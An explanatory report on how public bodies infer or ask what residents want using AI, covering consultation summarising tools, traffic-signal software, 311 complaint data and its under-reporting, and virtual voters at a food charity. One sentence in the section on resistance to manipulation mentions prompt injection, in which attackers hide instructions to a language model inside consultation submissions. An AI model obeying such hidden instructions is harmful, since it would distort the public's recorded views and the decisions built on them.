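# Inferred and Directly Elicited Preferences in AI-Run Public Decisions

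## What it means to infer or to ask what people want

An AI-run public decision is one that software makes or shapes for a public body, such as a city council, a ministry or a benefits office. City halls already use chatbots to handle residents' questions, algorithms to pick which roads to repair and programs to drive administrative decisions, according to Gibson (2026) in *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities*.

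Some of these tasks require knowing what people want, and it is not always obvious which. Inspection data can show which road surfaces are damaged, but dividing a limited repair budget among them also involves public priorities, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026) points out. To decide whether to mend the road that carries the most cars first or the one outside the hospital, the council needs some account of what its stakeholders (the people and groups the decision affects) want.

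The council can ask people what they want by holding a vote, sending out a survey or convening a meeting. An elicited preference is a want that someone states in answer to a question about the matter at hand. The council can also work out what people want from data. An inferred preference is a want that a model attributes to someone who wasn't asked about that matter, even if they were asked about others. If a man has answered forty survey questions about housing and none about roads, his stated preferences on housing are elicited, and any preferences a model attributes to him on roads are inferred.

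### Summarising, recommending, deciding

*Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) describes a continuum of automation in administrative decisions, which are legally binding rulings on a single person or firm. At one end, a system gathers data and presents them to an official. Further along, it also suggests a decision. At the far end, it makes the decision without any official involved. These three degrees of automation also apply to decisions about things people share, such as streets, budgets and building plans.

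Some English councils have tried using software to summarise public comments on their local plans, the documents that guide future building in an area. The London borough of Greenwich received 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and had three months to process them and revise its plan. It was one of five authorities that tried PlanAI, a program developed by Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool. According to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post from the British housing and local government ministry, the tool gives no advice or recommendations and does not weight views. But its summaries still affect what officials see. Some of the early thematic reports did not show how many responses lay behind each issue, and Greenwich found that the program had attached some comments to the wrong policy. An official who reads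 that residents "raised flooding and parking" might plan differently if she knew that four hundred had written about flooding and three about parking. Central government has a similar tool, which is due for full rollout across departments in 2027, according to its notice, *Consult* (2026).

Google's Project Green Light, an everyday example of software that recommends, models traffic from driving trends in Google Maps and proposes new signal timings to cities. Boston's traffic engineers have adopted its proposals at 114 intersections, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. Google Research describes a dashboard on which engineers accept or reject each suggestion. Their review matters because the program serves one particular want. When Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* looked at it, Green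 Light optimised for a single variable, fewer stops for private cars. Engineers in Manchester often ignored its suggestions because they had deliberately set the lights in many places to favour buses. An engineer who did not know this would have had no reason to object. MoveTheNeedle.news remarks that an approval step protects little if the employee cannot assess what the software proposes.

Roehl's example of software that decides alone comes from the Netherlands, where an account from 2002 already described fully automated handling of minor traffic offences and of student grants and loans. These systems need no theory of what the public wants, because the legislature settled that beforehand in the rules on fines and grants. Software does need one when the rules leave it a real choice. Adaptive traffic signals, for example, decide who waits and who goes, while a controller watches and can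 step in. Virtual voters, which are statistical models of individual people's choices that vote in their place, would also make such choices.

How much a city automates a decision does not determine whether it asks residents what they want or infers it. A program that counts residents' ballots and funds the winning projects makes the whole decision without inferring any preferences. It needs only an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. A program that scans social media for the public mood and writes a memo infers every preference it reports, but leaves the official free to decide.

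### From traces to deliberation

The easiest evidence to collect is what people already do, such as the journeys their phones record and the boardings ticket gates record. Economists call this revealed preference, assuming that a choice reveals what the chooser prefers. But any stretch of behaviour fits many possible wants, as Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. A woman who drives to work every morning although the bus is faster may love driving, or she may never have looked at the timetable. The record of her trips is the same either way, so a modeller can choose between these explanations only by assuming something about how rational she is. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a formal proof that, without normative assumptions, no observer can learn both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from behaviour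 alone.

Behaviour also shows only how people choose among the options they have. Passenger counts, for example, don't show who would use a bus route that does not exist. And people with few options may have come to want less as a result, a worry that Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Residents who have never had a decent bus service may not appear to miss it.

Predictions from demographics are based on survey answers, though usually other people's. The modeller works out how the answers vary with age, sex, income or district, then uses that pattern to predict what people who never took the survey want. Two neighbours with the same traits get the same prediction. Such a model may closely estimate the share of a district that favours a bus lane and still be of little use for telling which of the two neighbours favours it.

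Predictions based on a person's own earlier answers can distinguish between the neighbours. The modeller asks each of them about some matters and predicts what they would say about others. Virtual voters work this way, as do many digital twins, which are language models that use detailed data about one real person to answer as that person would. How much the earlier answers help depends on how closely the old questions resemble the new one, and an unexpected proposal may resemble none of them.

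In a direct vote, people state their own preferences on the matter at hand, so nobody has to guess what those who vote want. But people may not report their preferences honestly, and the phrasing of a question can influence them, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* notes. Voters can also choose only from the options the ballot's writer provides, so a resident who would like the bus lane to run only at rush hour cannot say so if the choices are yes and no.

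In a vote after deliberation, people answer the same question after receiving information and discussing the matter with others. Their considered preference is what they want at that point. Citizens' assemblies, which are randomly selected panels that hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, are the best-known way to elicit it. They require far more of each participant than a ballot does, so few people take part in one. They also give influence to whoever picks the evidence.

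### Why the boundary is not sharp

The first three of these methods rely mainly on inference and the last two mainly on asking, but in practice each group uses some of both.

Models that predict what people want learn from answers people have already given. A demographic model needs survey responses, and a model of one person needs that person's replies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), adapted language models to the choices that Brazilian volunteers had made between pairs of policy proposals, so that the models could predict the volunteers' choices on proposals they had not evaluated.

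AI models now process responses to public consultations too. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes governments that use AI both to follow online discourse ("social listening") and to analyse what citizens submit through formal channels. France's 2019 national debate gathered 1.9 million submissions through an online platform, and an AI tool analysed and clustered them. Suppose a resident writes three paragraphs against a bus lane because it would remove the parking bay outside a clinic. The program classifies her response as "opposes the lane", but she would accept the lane if the bay stayed. Although she answered the council's question in full, the official receives a preference that the program inferred incorrectly.

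Some respondents evidently mind having AI summarise their responses. Greater Cambridge let people opt out of this in its latest local plan consultation, on the advice of its information governance team. MHCLG reports that about 5% did so, and staff analysed their responses by hand. The opt-out rate doesn't show whether the other 95% were content with the program or hadn't given it much thought.

When a figure is labeled "what residents want", it helps to know which steps the residents took themselves and which a model took for them.

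### Accurate about what?

A resident drives to work along a road where the council proposes a bus lane. On Monday she tells a pollster that she opposes it. On Saturday she learns at a public session that the lane would cost less than she had assumed, add two minutes to her drive and save the bus passengers behind her ten minutes each. She talks it over with a few of those passengers and votes in favour, then drives to work as before the following Monday.

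It is consistent that her current opinion on the first Monday was against the lane, her considered preference on Saturday was for it, and her behaviour did not change. Suppose a model had used her earlier survey answers to predict "against". Its developers would find the prediction right if they checked it against the poll, but wrong if they checked it against Saturday's vote. A second model, which predicts from her phone's location that she will go on driving, is also right, but about her travel. A council that treats her driving as opposition to the lane will get her poll answer right and her vote wrong.

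There may be no good way to say which of these she really wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) notes that, for AI agents in general, a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences diverge, which complicates any evaluation of the agent. The right target depends on the decision, even though the considered preference rests on better information. A bus operator deciding how many vehicles to run needs to know how people behave. A campaign forecasting next week's referendum needs current opinion, whether or not it is informed. A council with a thirty-year transport plan has more reason to care what people would think once they knew what the plan involved.

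Considered preferences are also the hardest of the three to check. Gabriel discusses a related idea, the preferences a person would have if she were rational and informed, and observes that reaching them requires correcting the preferences one actually observes. Someone has to decide how to make that correction. A considered preference in the sense above is more modest, because it is what a person in fact says after real information and discussion. It can therefore be observed, but only in people who have been through that process. For everyone who stayed at home on Saturday, there is no vote to check a prediction against. Any claim to have predicted a whole city's considered preferences therefore extrapolates from the few who deliberated.

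An accuracy figure is incomplete without a statement of what the model predicts. A model described as "80% accurate" could be predicting poll answers, the journeys people make, or their votes after discussion, and accuracy on one of these is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

### Four tests

Even when it is settled what a model should predict, its accuracy can be measured in two ways. Individual accuracy is the share of people whose answers the model predicts correctly. Aggregate error is the gap between the predicted and actual results for the whole population. Suppose that 60 of 100 residents favour the bus lane and 40 oppose it. One model mistakes ten supporters for opponents and ten opponents for supporters. It gets 80 people right, and because its errors cancel, it predicts the true result of 60 to 40, so its aggregate error is zero. Another model's only errors are mistaking twenty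 supporters for opponents. It also gets 80 people right, but it predicts that the lane will lose 40 to 60, an aggregate error of twenty percentage points.

Legitimacy concerns whether a decision deserves acceptance and whether people accept it. Scholars of the European Union long judged it by two criteria, participation by the people (input) and effectiveness for the people (output). Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds a third, "throughput", which is how effective, open, inclusive and accountable the process of governing is. A flawless prediction that 60 residents want the lane could lead to the same decision as a vote, but without anyone having had a say. The reaction of the other 40 shows most clearly whether that matters to people. Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the acceptance of a decision as fair by those who wanted a different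 one.

Resistance to manipulation is how hard it is to change a method's outcome with false or strategic input. Each method has its own weaknesses. Someone can fake journeys, lie in a survey that will be used to train a model, or flood a consultation with machine-written submissions, which the OECD lists among the things moderators have to stop. Where a language model reads the submissions, an attacker can also hide instructions to the model in the text, a technique called prompt injection that Gudiño-Rosero studies. The body that runs the process can also manipulate it, since it picks the data, the question and the briefing. A neighbour who openly persuades the resident changes what she wants, whereas a manipulator changes the outcome without changing what she wants. This distinction is less clear when the person who selects the briefing also has a stake in the result.

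Finally, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an elected council or an ombudsman. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Schmidt counts accountability as part of throughput, but it deserves separate treatment because a process can be open and inclusive and still leave nobody who must answer for its result. Software can produce something that looks like an explanation, but it cannot be voted out or dismissed, so the actor has to be a person or public body that understands the output well enough to defend it. Understanding the output can be difficult even with traffic lights. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* reports that the city made its agreement without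 competitive bidding because Green Light relies on Google's own map data and a closed machine-learning platform. A Vancouver engineer who can explain to the council why she accepted a new signal timing may find it harder to explain why the platform proposed it.

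## Reading public wants from complaints, movement and online posts

A resident who calls the city about a broken street light is asking only for that light to be fixed. If the council later counts such calls to decide which districts get new lighting, it infers what she and her neighbours want from the lighting budget without asking them. Travel records and social media posts are even less direct evidence of what people want, because people create them while catching a bus or talking to friends.

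To use complaints, movement data and online posts, a city has to collect them, sort them by subject, link them to places, score the results and then send money or crews. Service hotlines are the best-documented case.

### From a phone call to a repair crew

In many North American cities, residents dial 311 to report non-emergency problems. Chicago's line receives 2.2 to 2.3 million requests a year by phone, website and app and through councillors' offices, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026). Beijing's equivalent, the 12345 hotline, received about 25.8 million in 2025, according to China Daily's *AI and multilingual services empower Beijing's 12345 hotline* (2026).

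Some cities now use software to take complaints. Beijing Daily's *一条热线“跑”出城市治理新速度* (2026) describes an AI agent in a city app that transcribes a spoken complaint about uncollected rubbish, then asks for the address, how long the rubbish has been there and whether the resident has contacted the property manager. Cincinnati added an automated chat assistant for 311 requests in March 2026 (City of Cincinnati, *ECC Launches First-In-Region Chat Technology for 311 City Services*, 2026). But in Riverside, California, 93% of 311 callers choose a human over the AI, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). New York's app steers users to an AI search, which failed to find the right answer for "sewer backup" in a test described in *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks* (Donnelly, 2026). A user who gives up at that point may leave no complaint for the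 city to count.

Next, each request needs a category, which usually determines the department that receives it. Kansas City announced in 2025 that it would use AI to categorise and route requests, according to Axios' *Kansas City will start using AI to improve 311 services* (2025). Categories also limit what a city can count. San José offered six in 2020, and the largest, "Other Issues", held about a third of all requests since 2018. The City of San José reports that fifteen employees routed more than 50,000 of these a year by hand. Analysing the requests' text helped the city add categories, which cut the uncategorised share of its 2018–2023 requests from 30% to 6%.

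Software can do this sorting more accurately than staff. In *AI Appeals Processor*, Beskorovainyi (2026) evaluated a classifier he had helped build for Russian-language appeals to government. The best model correctly sorted 82% of 1,500 test appeals into three types, compared with 67% for individual operators. Most of the remaining errors arose because the legal definitions of the types overlap and many appeals contain two requests, problems that a better model would not fix.

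The request also needs a location. Beijing's agent shows the resident a point on a map to confirm, and a screen at the hotline's centre displays requests as a heat map by district. Scoring rules for requests vary. New York's parks department gives priority to problems that are hazardous, have more reports or were reported earlier. Beijing's "one issue a month" programme selects frequent complaints and looks for a common cause. Beijing Daily credits it with tackling more than 70 problems and producing over 500 policies. Any rule that gives priority to problems with more reports also gives people a reason to submit as many as they can.

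Finally, someone has to do the work that a request calls for. In Chicago, a request generates one or more work orders, each with its own target time. For a sewer cave-in, the public at first sees a target of 20 days, although the targets for the full series of work orders add up to 110 days. *One number, and the city answers* (2026), an article in the state-run Beijing Review, reports that some 10,000 bicycles blocked the roads at Beijing's Shahe subway station at peak times, and that the local government tried eleven fixes before building a four-storey parking structure.

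Travel records and online posts go through the same steps as complaints, with more guesswork. A transport agency gathers phone locations or fare-card taps, splits them into trips and guesses where each traveller lives. It then scales the result up to the whole population and adds buses where the flows are largest. With social media, a program has to guess what a post is about, whether its author is complaining and which district she means, all of which a 311 caller usually states.

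### Two districts with a hundred broken lights

Complaint counts depend on two things at once:

expected reports = incidents × reporting rate

The reporting rate here is the share of incidents that somebody reports. Suppose two districts each have 100 broken street lights, and the reporting rate is 60% in the first and 20% in the second. If the city can afford 40 repairs and divides them in proportion to reports, the first district gets 30 and the second gets 10, despite equal need. That leaves 70 lights dark in the first district and 90 in the second.

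The mistake is not visible in the two totals. Sixty reports could mean that residents reported 60% of 100 broken lights, or all of 60 broken lights. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes this as an identifiability problem, meaning that the observed count alone does not determine both the true count and the reporting rate.

To find out whether reporting rates differ, researchers need a measure of the problem other than complaints. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, built one for heating and hot water in New York. They trained a model on building records to predict which of about 140,000 rental buildings would have a violation, then compared its predictions with complaints from the 2016–17 heating season. In 19,317 buildings, or 13.8%, the model predicted a violation but nobody had complained. Neighbourhoods with many such buildings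 had more unemployment, more minority residents and more people with limited English than those where residents complained although the model predicted no violation. The true share of buildings with unreported problems was probably lower than 13.8%. The model was only 75% accurate, and the city had issued heating violations to just 5% of the buildings in the three preceding seasons, so many of the buildings without complaints may have had no problem to report.

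The evidence from Kansas City is firmer because inspectors had scored the streets there. *Bias in smart city governance* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2020) compared 311 requests with the condition of 29,884 street segments and with 21,046 responses to a survey of residents. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report bad streets, even though their streets were worse and they were less satisfied with city services. Their lower satisfaction makes it hard to argue that they reported less because they didn't mind.

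The pattern may not hold everywhere. Earlier studies of Boston and San Francisco, cited in a research abstract on the governance innovation website The Living Library, found that 311 did not bias the city's response against poorer residents or ethnic minorities. Kontokosta and Hong object that few studies of 311 had compared complaints with actual conditions.

### Correcting the count with repeat reports

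Inspecting every street is expensive. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to estimate reporting rates from the reports alone. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is down. Any later reports of the same tree, before the city deals with it, show how readily people there report. Liu and colleagues therefore start the clock at the first report, count the repeats and divide by the time elapsed:

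reports per day = repeat reports ÷ days between first report and response, summed over all incidents

This rate is measured in reports per day, not as a proportion. If reports arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per day, the average wait for the first is 1/λ days, and the chance of at least one within T days is 1 − e^(−λT).

In the street light example, suppose that a routine patrol fixes every light 30 days after it fails. In the first district, the 60 reported lights spend a combined 1,000 days waiting for the patrol after their first reports, and residents file 30 repeat reports in that time. That is 0.03 repeat reports per light per day, which implies a 59% chance that a broken light is reported within 30 days. Dividing 60 by 0.59 gives an estimate of about 100 broken lights. In the second district, the 20 reported lights wait a combined 270 days and receive two repeat reports.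 This implies a 20% chance of a report, so the estimate is again about 100. One more repeat report would have lowered that estimate to about 70, and one fewer would have raised it to about 190. The correction is therefore least certain in the places that report least, which are the places it is meant to help.

Liu and colleagues reduce this noise by pooling data across types of problem and neighbouring areas. They applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees and more than 900,000 requests in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others, even for similar problems. They estimate that a hazardous tree in poor condition is first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. In New York, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and larger white populations tended to report faster, though some of these relationships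 differed in Chicago.

The researchers could check the estimates because Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on 4 August 2020 and damaged thousands of trees at a known time. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, but for single incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The method is much better suited to comparing neighbourhoods than to predicting when someone will report a particular tree.

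The method relies on repeat reports, so the city must record which reports concern the same incident. Chicago's inspector general found that the software often fails to link duplicates and that departments then find their own ways to handle them. Street crews may close a duplicate as "already completed", while building inspectors mark it "no cause", as if there had been no problem. An analyst who took these labels literally would miss repeat reports. The reports must also come from people acting independently. This is plausible for a pothole but less so for bedbugs in a block of flats, where tenants talk to each other and may leave the call to one of them.

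Even when these assumptions hold, the method estimates only how fast people report incidents. Estimating the number of incidents also requires an assumption about how long unreported ones last, which the patrol supplied in the example. The number of broken lights also doesn't measure what residents want. Some people don't report a light because they have no time or expect no answer, while others would rather the city spent the money on a playground. The correction treats both groups' silence as under-reporting, so it removes a little of the evidence about the second group's preferences that the raw count contained.

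A city that has some inspections can combine them with reports. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million New York reports with about a million inspection ratings, leaving out inspections that complaints had probably triggered. Estimates from a model trained only on reports had a correlation of just 0.10 with the inspectors' ratings, against 0.53 for a model trained on both. But the reports-only model was better at predicting future reports (0.54 against 0.24), so a city that chose its software by how well it forecast complaints would pick the model that matched the inspectors' ratings less closely. The ratings covered only five of the 139 types of problem, so the combined model's estimates for the rest depend on the assumption that people report them much as they report those five.

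### Journeys nobody can make

Records of use have a similar weakness. According to *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026), the observed use of a public service reflects both demand and access. A missing bus route has no passengers to count. Phone location records help a little if people already make the journey by car or with two changes, but they cannot show trips that were never made, such as a hospital appointment someone skipped for lack of transport.

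Complaints can reveal some of the options people lack. In Baoshan, a mountain township outside Beijing, the nearest village is about 50 km from the township's centre, and residents said they had to cross two mountains to buy a bag of salt. A planner with only sales figures might have concluded that they bought little. After villagers called the 12345 hotline, the township sent mobile shops and power stations to 25 villages, according to *One number, and the city answers*.

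But people complain only about what they think could change. Kontokosta and Hong suggest that someone used to seeing rodents in her building may be less likely to report one than someone who sees one for the first time. This is Sen's worry about people with few options. Correcting for duplicate complaints does not remove the problem, since her neighbours are probably used to the rodents too.

### Who posts, and who only travels

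People who post about the city online are not a random sample of its residents. They have an account, are used to writing in public and usually hold a strong opinion. If one resident writes forty posts against a bus lane, a program that counts posts will record forty objections. Counting each author once fixes this, and weighting by age or district can help when profiles include those details. Neither method corrects for differences between residents of the same age and district who care enough to post and those who don't.

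Boston's 311 app shows how much the reporting channel affects which complaints a city receives. Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems* reports that after the app's launch in 2015, requests rose by 82.3% across Boston and by 234.5% in Jamaica Plain, where residents are younger and better educated than in the city as a whole. Parking enforcement went from under 1% of the neighbourhood's requests to 17%. The app had made parking violations much easier to report, which probably explains the increase better than a change in drivers' behaviour.

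Despite these faults, traces have advantages that are hard to get any other way. They cost little to gather, because the city or a phone company already collects them to run a service. They are also plentiful. Over four years, Kansas City received 21,046 survey responses and about 400,000 service requests. Traces arrive continuously, whereas New York rates each street only about once a year. The city's parks department received 15,266 requests on the day Isaias struck, compared with about 200 on a usual day. Traces also include people who never attend a meeting. A cleaner who starts work at 5 a.m. is unlikely to spend an evening discussing bus timetables, but her fare card records her trips.

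A city can keep these advantages and still act on what it knows about reporting rates. New York's parks department has been considering several ways to do so, according to Liu and colleagues. It could rank problems by when they probably began instead of when someone first reported them, assign more crews to neighbourhoods where people are slow to report problems, or send inspectors there without waiting for a call.

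## Models trained on stakeholders' own choices

In virtual democracy, stakeholders judge made-up cases of the kind a public body has to decide, and software uses their answers to predict how each of them would judge real ones. A planner who relies on fare card data, by contrast, can see that someone took a bus but has to guess what she wants.

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, by Kahng, Lee and colleagues, describes a method for automating group decisions. People compare pairs of sample cases, and a program fits a model of each person's choices. When a real case arrives, these models act as virtual voters and rank the options, and an aggregation rule combines their rankings. The method suits decisions that come up too often for people to vote on each one.

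### From a comparison to a vote

The model gives each option a score, called its utility, by multiplying each of the option's features by a weight and adding up the results. A common formula then turns two utilities into the chance that the person picks option a over option b:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b)))

Here u_a and u_b are the two utilities. When they are equal the chance is 50%, and it approaches 100% as a's lead grows.

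Suppose a volunteer driver compares two food pantries, A and B. A's clients are in greater need, which adds 1.2 to its utility. But A is 20 minutes farther away, and each minute subtracts 0.05, or 1.0 in all. A's lead is therefore 0.2, and the predicted chance that she chooses A is 55%. If A were only five minutes farther away, its lead would be 0.95 and the chance 72%. At 24 minutes the two pantries would tie, so the weights imply that she thinks the needier pantry is worth up to 24 minutes of extra driving.

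The program looks for the weights that make her answers most probable, without asking her for the weights directly. If she keeps choosing needy pantries despite long drives, the weight on need goes up.

### Twenty-three virtual voters at a food charity

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Like many public bodies, it has to divide something scarce among people with competing claims. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, sometimes more than 100 times a day, and often based the choice on convenience. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

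Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building virtual voters with the charity's stakeholders. Three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers took part (a couple who answered together counted as one volunteer). All but one of them were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked, so pantry staff spoke for them. The models therefore reflected other people's views of what was best for the group with the most at stake.

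Each participant first spent an hour on 40 to 50 comparisons between two invented recipients. The recipients differed in travel time, number of clients, local income and poverty, access to fresh food and how much the organisation had recently received. Participants who stayed on also wrote scoring rules that gave points to each factor, and 13 then made another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their models.

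To test the models, Lee and colleagues asked for 50 new comparisons. Across the 14 participants with full results, the trained models predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rules 78%. The trained models' accuracy for individual participants ranged from 56%, barely better than chance, to 94%. The researchers noticed that accuracy was low for people who said they had applied their own rules inconsistently.

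Ten of the 15 people who finished chose the trained model to represent them, and five chose their handwritten rules. One of the five, who worked for a recipient organisation, chose his rules even though they matched only 76% of his answers and the trained model matched 90%. He didn't trust his case-by-case answers and thought policy should follow from principles. An employee noticed that comparisons made her think about driving times, while writing rules made her think about poverty. She chose the model trained on her comparisons. The accuracy test cannot settle which of them was right, because it assumes the comparison answers are correct.

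Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because only three employees shared that 46%, each employee's model had about eight times the weight of a donor's.

### What the votes changed

The researchers ran the finished system on 1,760 donations that the charity handled between March and August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

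| | Dispatchers | Virtual voters |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The more even spread is weak evidence of the stakeholders' values, because picking recipients at random produced a still lower Gini index, 32. Dispatchers tended to remember the places they had used recently, and any method without that habit would have spread the food more widely. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the models captured something people cared about, since random choice would not have produced it. But this was a simulation, which could not show whether volunteers would have signed up for the new routes.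 The actual tool also leaves the decision to a dispatcher, who sees twelve recommended recipients and could keep picking the familiar ones.

All participants said that involving several groups made the system seem fairer or more trustworthy, and eight came to view the charity more favorably. Nearly all were glad that a dispatcher made the final decision. One volunteer trusted the charity less afterwards because she saw that its employees gave little weight to poverty and income, though she still thought the system was fair. An employee learned that volunteers minded long drives less than she had assumed. The participants had all chosen to join the study and had spent hours with the researchers, so their reactions are a poor guide to how people at a pantry that never took part would feel about losing a delivery.

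The researchers built the tool into the charity's existing software and said their next step was to deploy it in the field. In a spring 2026 Harvard lecture, Procaccia (2026), who co-wrote the study, still illustrated the method with the 2019 results on past donations. Neither the study nor the lecture gives results from live use, such as how often dispatchers followed the recommendations.

### Counting votes that may be wrong

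Models that are right 83% of the time will sometimes vote differently from the people they represent. The aggregation rule should therefore, as far as possible, give the same result for the predicted rankings as for the true ones. The charity's system used the Borda count. With four options, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second gets two, the third gets one and the last gets none. The option with the most points wins.

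Suppose 55 voters rank four pantries A, B, C, D and another 45 rank them B, C, D, A. Suppose also that the models' only mistake is to swap the top two choices of one voter in five. That affects 11 voters in the first group and nine in the second.

| Pantry | Points from true rankings | Points from predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 165 | 154 |
| B | 245 | 247 |
| C | 145 | 154 |
| D | 45 | 45 |

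B wins on both the true and the predicted rankings, but A's smaller lead over C disappears on the predicted ones. A rule that compares pantries two at a time and goes by the majority does worse. On the true rankings, A beats B by 55 to 45, but on the predicted ones B beats A by 56 to 44. Adding more voters in the same proportions would not help, because the mistakes do not cancel out. Voters who prefer A put B right behind it, so a model easily confuses the two, but it is less likely to do so for voters who prefer B, because they put A last.

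Kahng and colleagues proved general versions of both results. For the Borda count with n voters, the predicted votes put any two options in the right order with probability at least 1 − ε^n, where ε can be arbitrarily small if the average gap in points per voter is wide enough. The risk of a mistake shrinks exponentially as voters are added. For the large family of rules that follow pairwise majorities, they constructed elections where the true majorities are large but the predicted votes very probably give a different ranking from the true votes.

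The Borda proof assumes that each person has a true ranking and that the model's prediction is a random scramble of it. The scramble follows the Mallows model, in which the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ is between 0 and 1. A higher φ means worse predictions. The proof also requires that predictions order pairs correctly more often than chance and that errors are independent across voters. It doesn't specify how large a gap in scores is enough, so the researchers ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. They found no mistakes for φ up to 0.3. With noisier predictions, mistakes mostly involved options with similar scores.

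The assumption most likely to fail at a real charity is that the models' errors are independent. One employee gave the example of a pantry that loves peaches because it makes peach pies. No factor in the system covers that, so every model makes the same error, and adding virtual voters would not correct it. The theorem also counts voters equally, whereas three employees held almost half the votes. Kahng and colleagues assumed the food models were about 90% accurate, above the 83% average on the new comparisons. The theorem still holds at 83%, but the options have to be farther apart.

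The Borda count has a price as well. In the example, 55 of the 100 voters think A is the best pantry of all, and it loses. Some people will find that a good compromise, since nobody ranks B below second, and others will call it overruling a majority. Resistance to prediction errors is no help in choosing between these views. (Participatory budgeting, which funds several projects at once, needs other rules again.)

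### Voting for people who are away

Virtual voters can also be used to replace only the people who miss a vote. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that make a series of decisions under rules designed to give minorities a turn. These rules track who has been getting their way, and absences distort that record. For example, one rule raises a voter's weight after each loss. If it counts absences as losses, someone who misses ten rounds returns with more influence than people who attended and sometimes won.

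An artificial delegate learns from the options that the voter it represents approved in earlier rounds, and votes only when she is away. In simulations, a majority of 14 voters and a minority of six made 50 decisions, each among five options. Absences generally made influence less equal and lengthened the runs of decisions in which a voter never got her way. Delegates brought both measures close to their levels under full turnout, except when voters were absent more than half the time and the delegates had too few past votes to learn from.

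All the voters were simulated. They judged each option by applying fixed weights to its features, with a little noise, and the delegates fitted a model of the same form, so these voters were about as easy to represent as any could be. Real absentees may also differ from people who attend, and someone who misses every meeting, such as a night worker, leaves no votes to learn from.

### Different answers on different days

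All of this assumes that people have fairly stable preferences for a model to find. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested that by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions recurred across sessions. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, answers to the three easy recurring questions hardly ever changed. On the three hard ones, people departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people never changed an answer. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice.

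The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers. Even models fitted to answers from an artificial decision-maker that never changed its rules agreed only 89% of the time.

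*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 404 people, found that answers to repeated questions changed 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. Models trained on the least steady people's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the steadiest people. In three of four tests, errors for the least steady group also increased as more questions passed since training. The study lasted about two weeks, but a city might want to use its virtual voters for years.

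The choice formula already allows for some inconsistency. It gives the volunteer driver a 45% chance of choosing pantry B, so she could answer differently on another day without having changed her mind. Boerstler and colleagues found that people wavered most when their own weights put the two patients close together, as the formula would predict. They may have been indifferent in these cases, but the choice still matters to the patients, and close cases also provide the most information about someone's weights.

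Pooling many people's votes averages out random inconsistency in their answers, but it helps less when the contest is close. Answers about one pair of patients split 53% to 47%, while individuals departed from their usual choice about 14% of the time, so it would be rash to call the patient with 53% the public's choice. The Borda theorem has the same limit, since its guarantee covers only options that are well apart.

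Some changes in people's answers reflect a change of mind rather than noise. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), someone who had worked on an AI system for allocating resources recalled that many stakeholders finished the comparisons with very different priorities than they started with. A person might begin by wanting resources close to home, then start to consider poverty and income because others might care about them. A volunteer at 412 Food Rescue sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, until writing out the rules persuaded her that size should not matter. Their later answers seem closer to a considered preference, although neither of them had to discuss the matter with anyone who disagreed.

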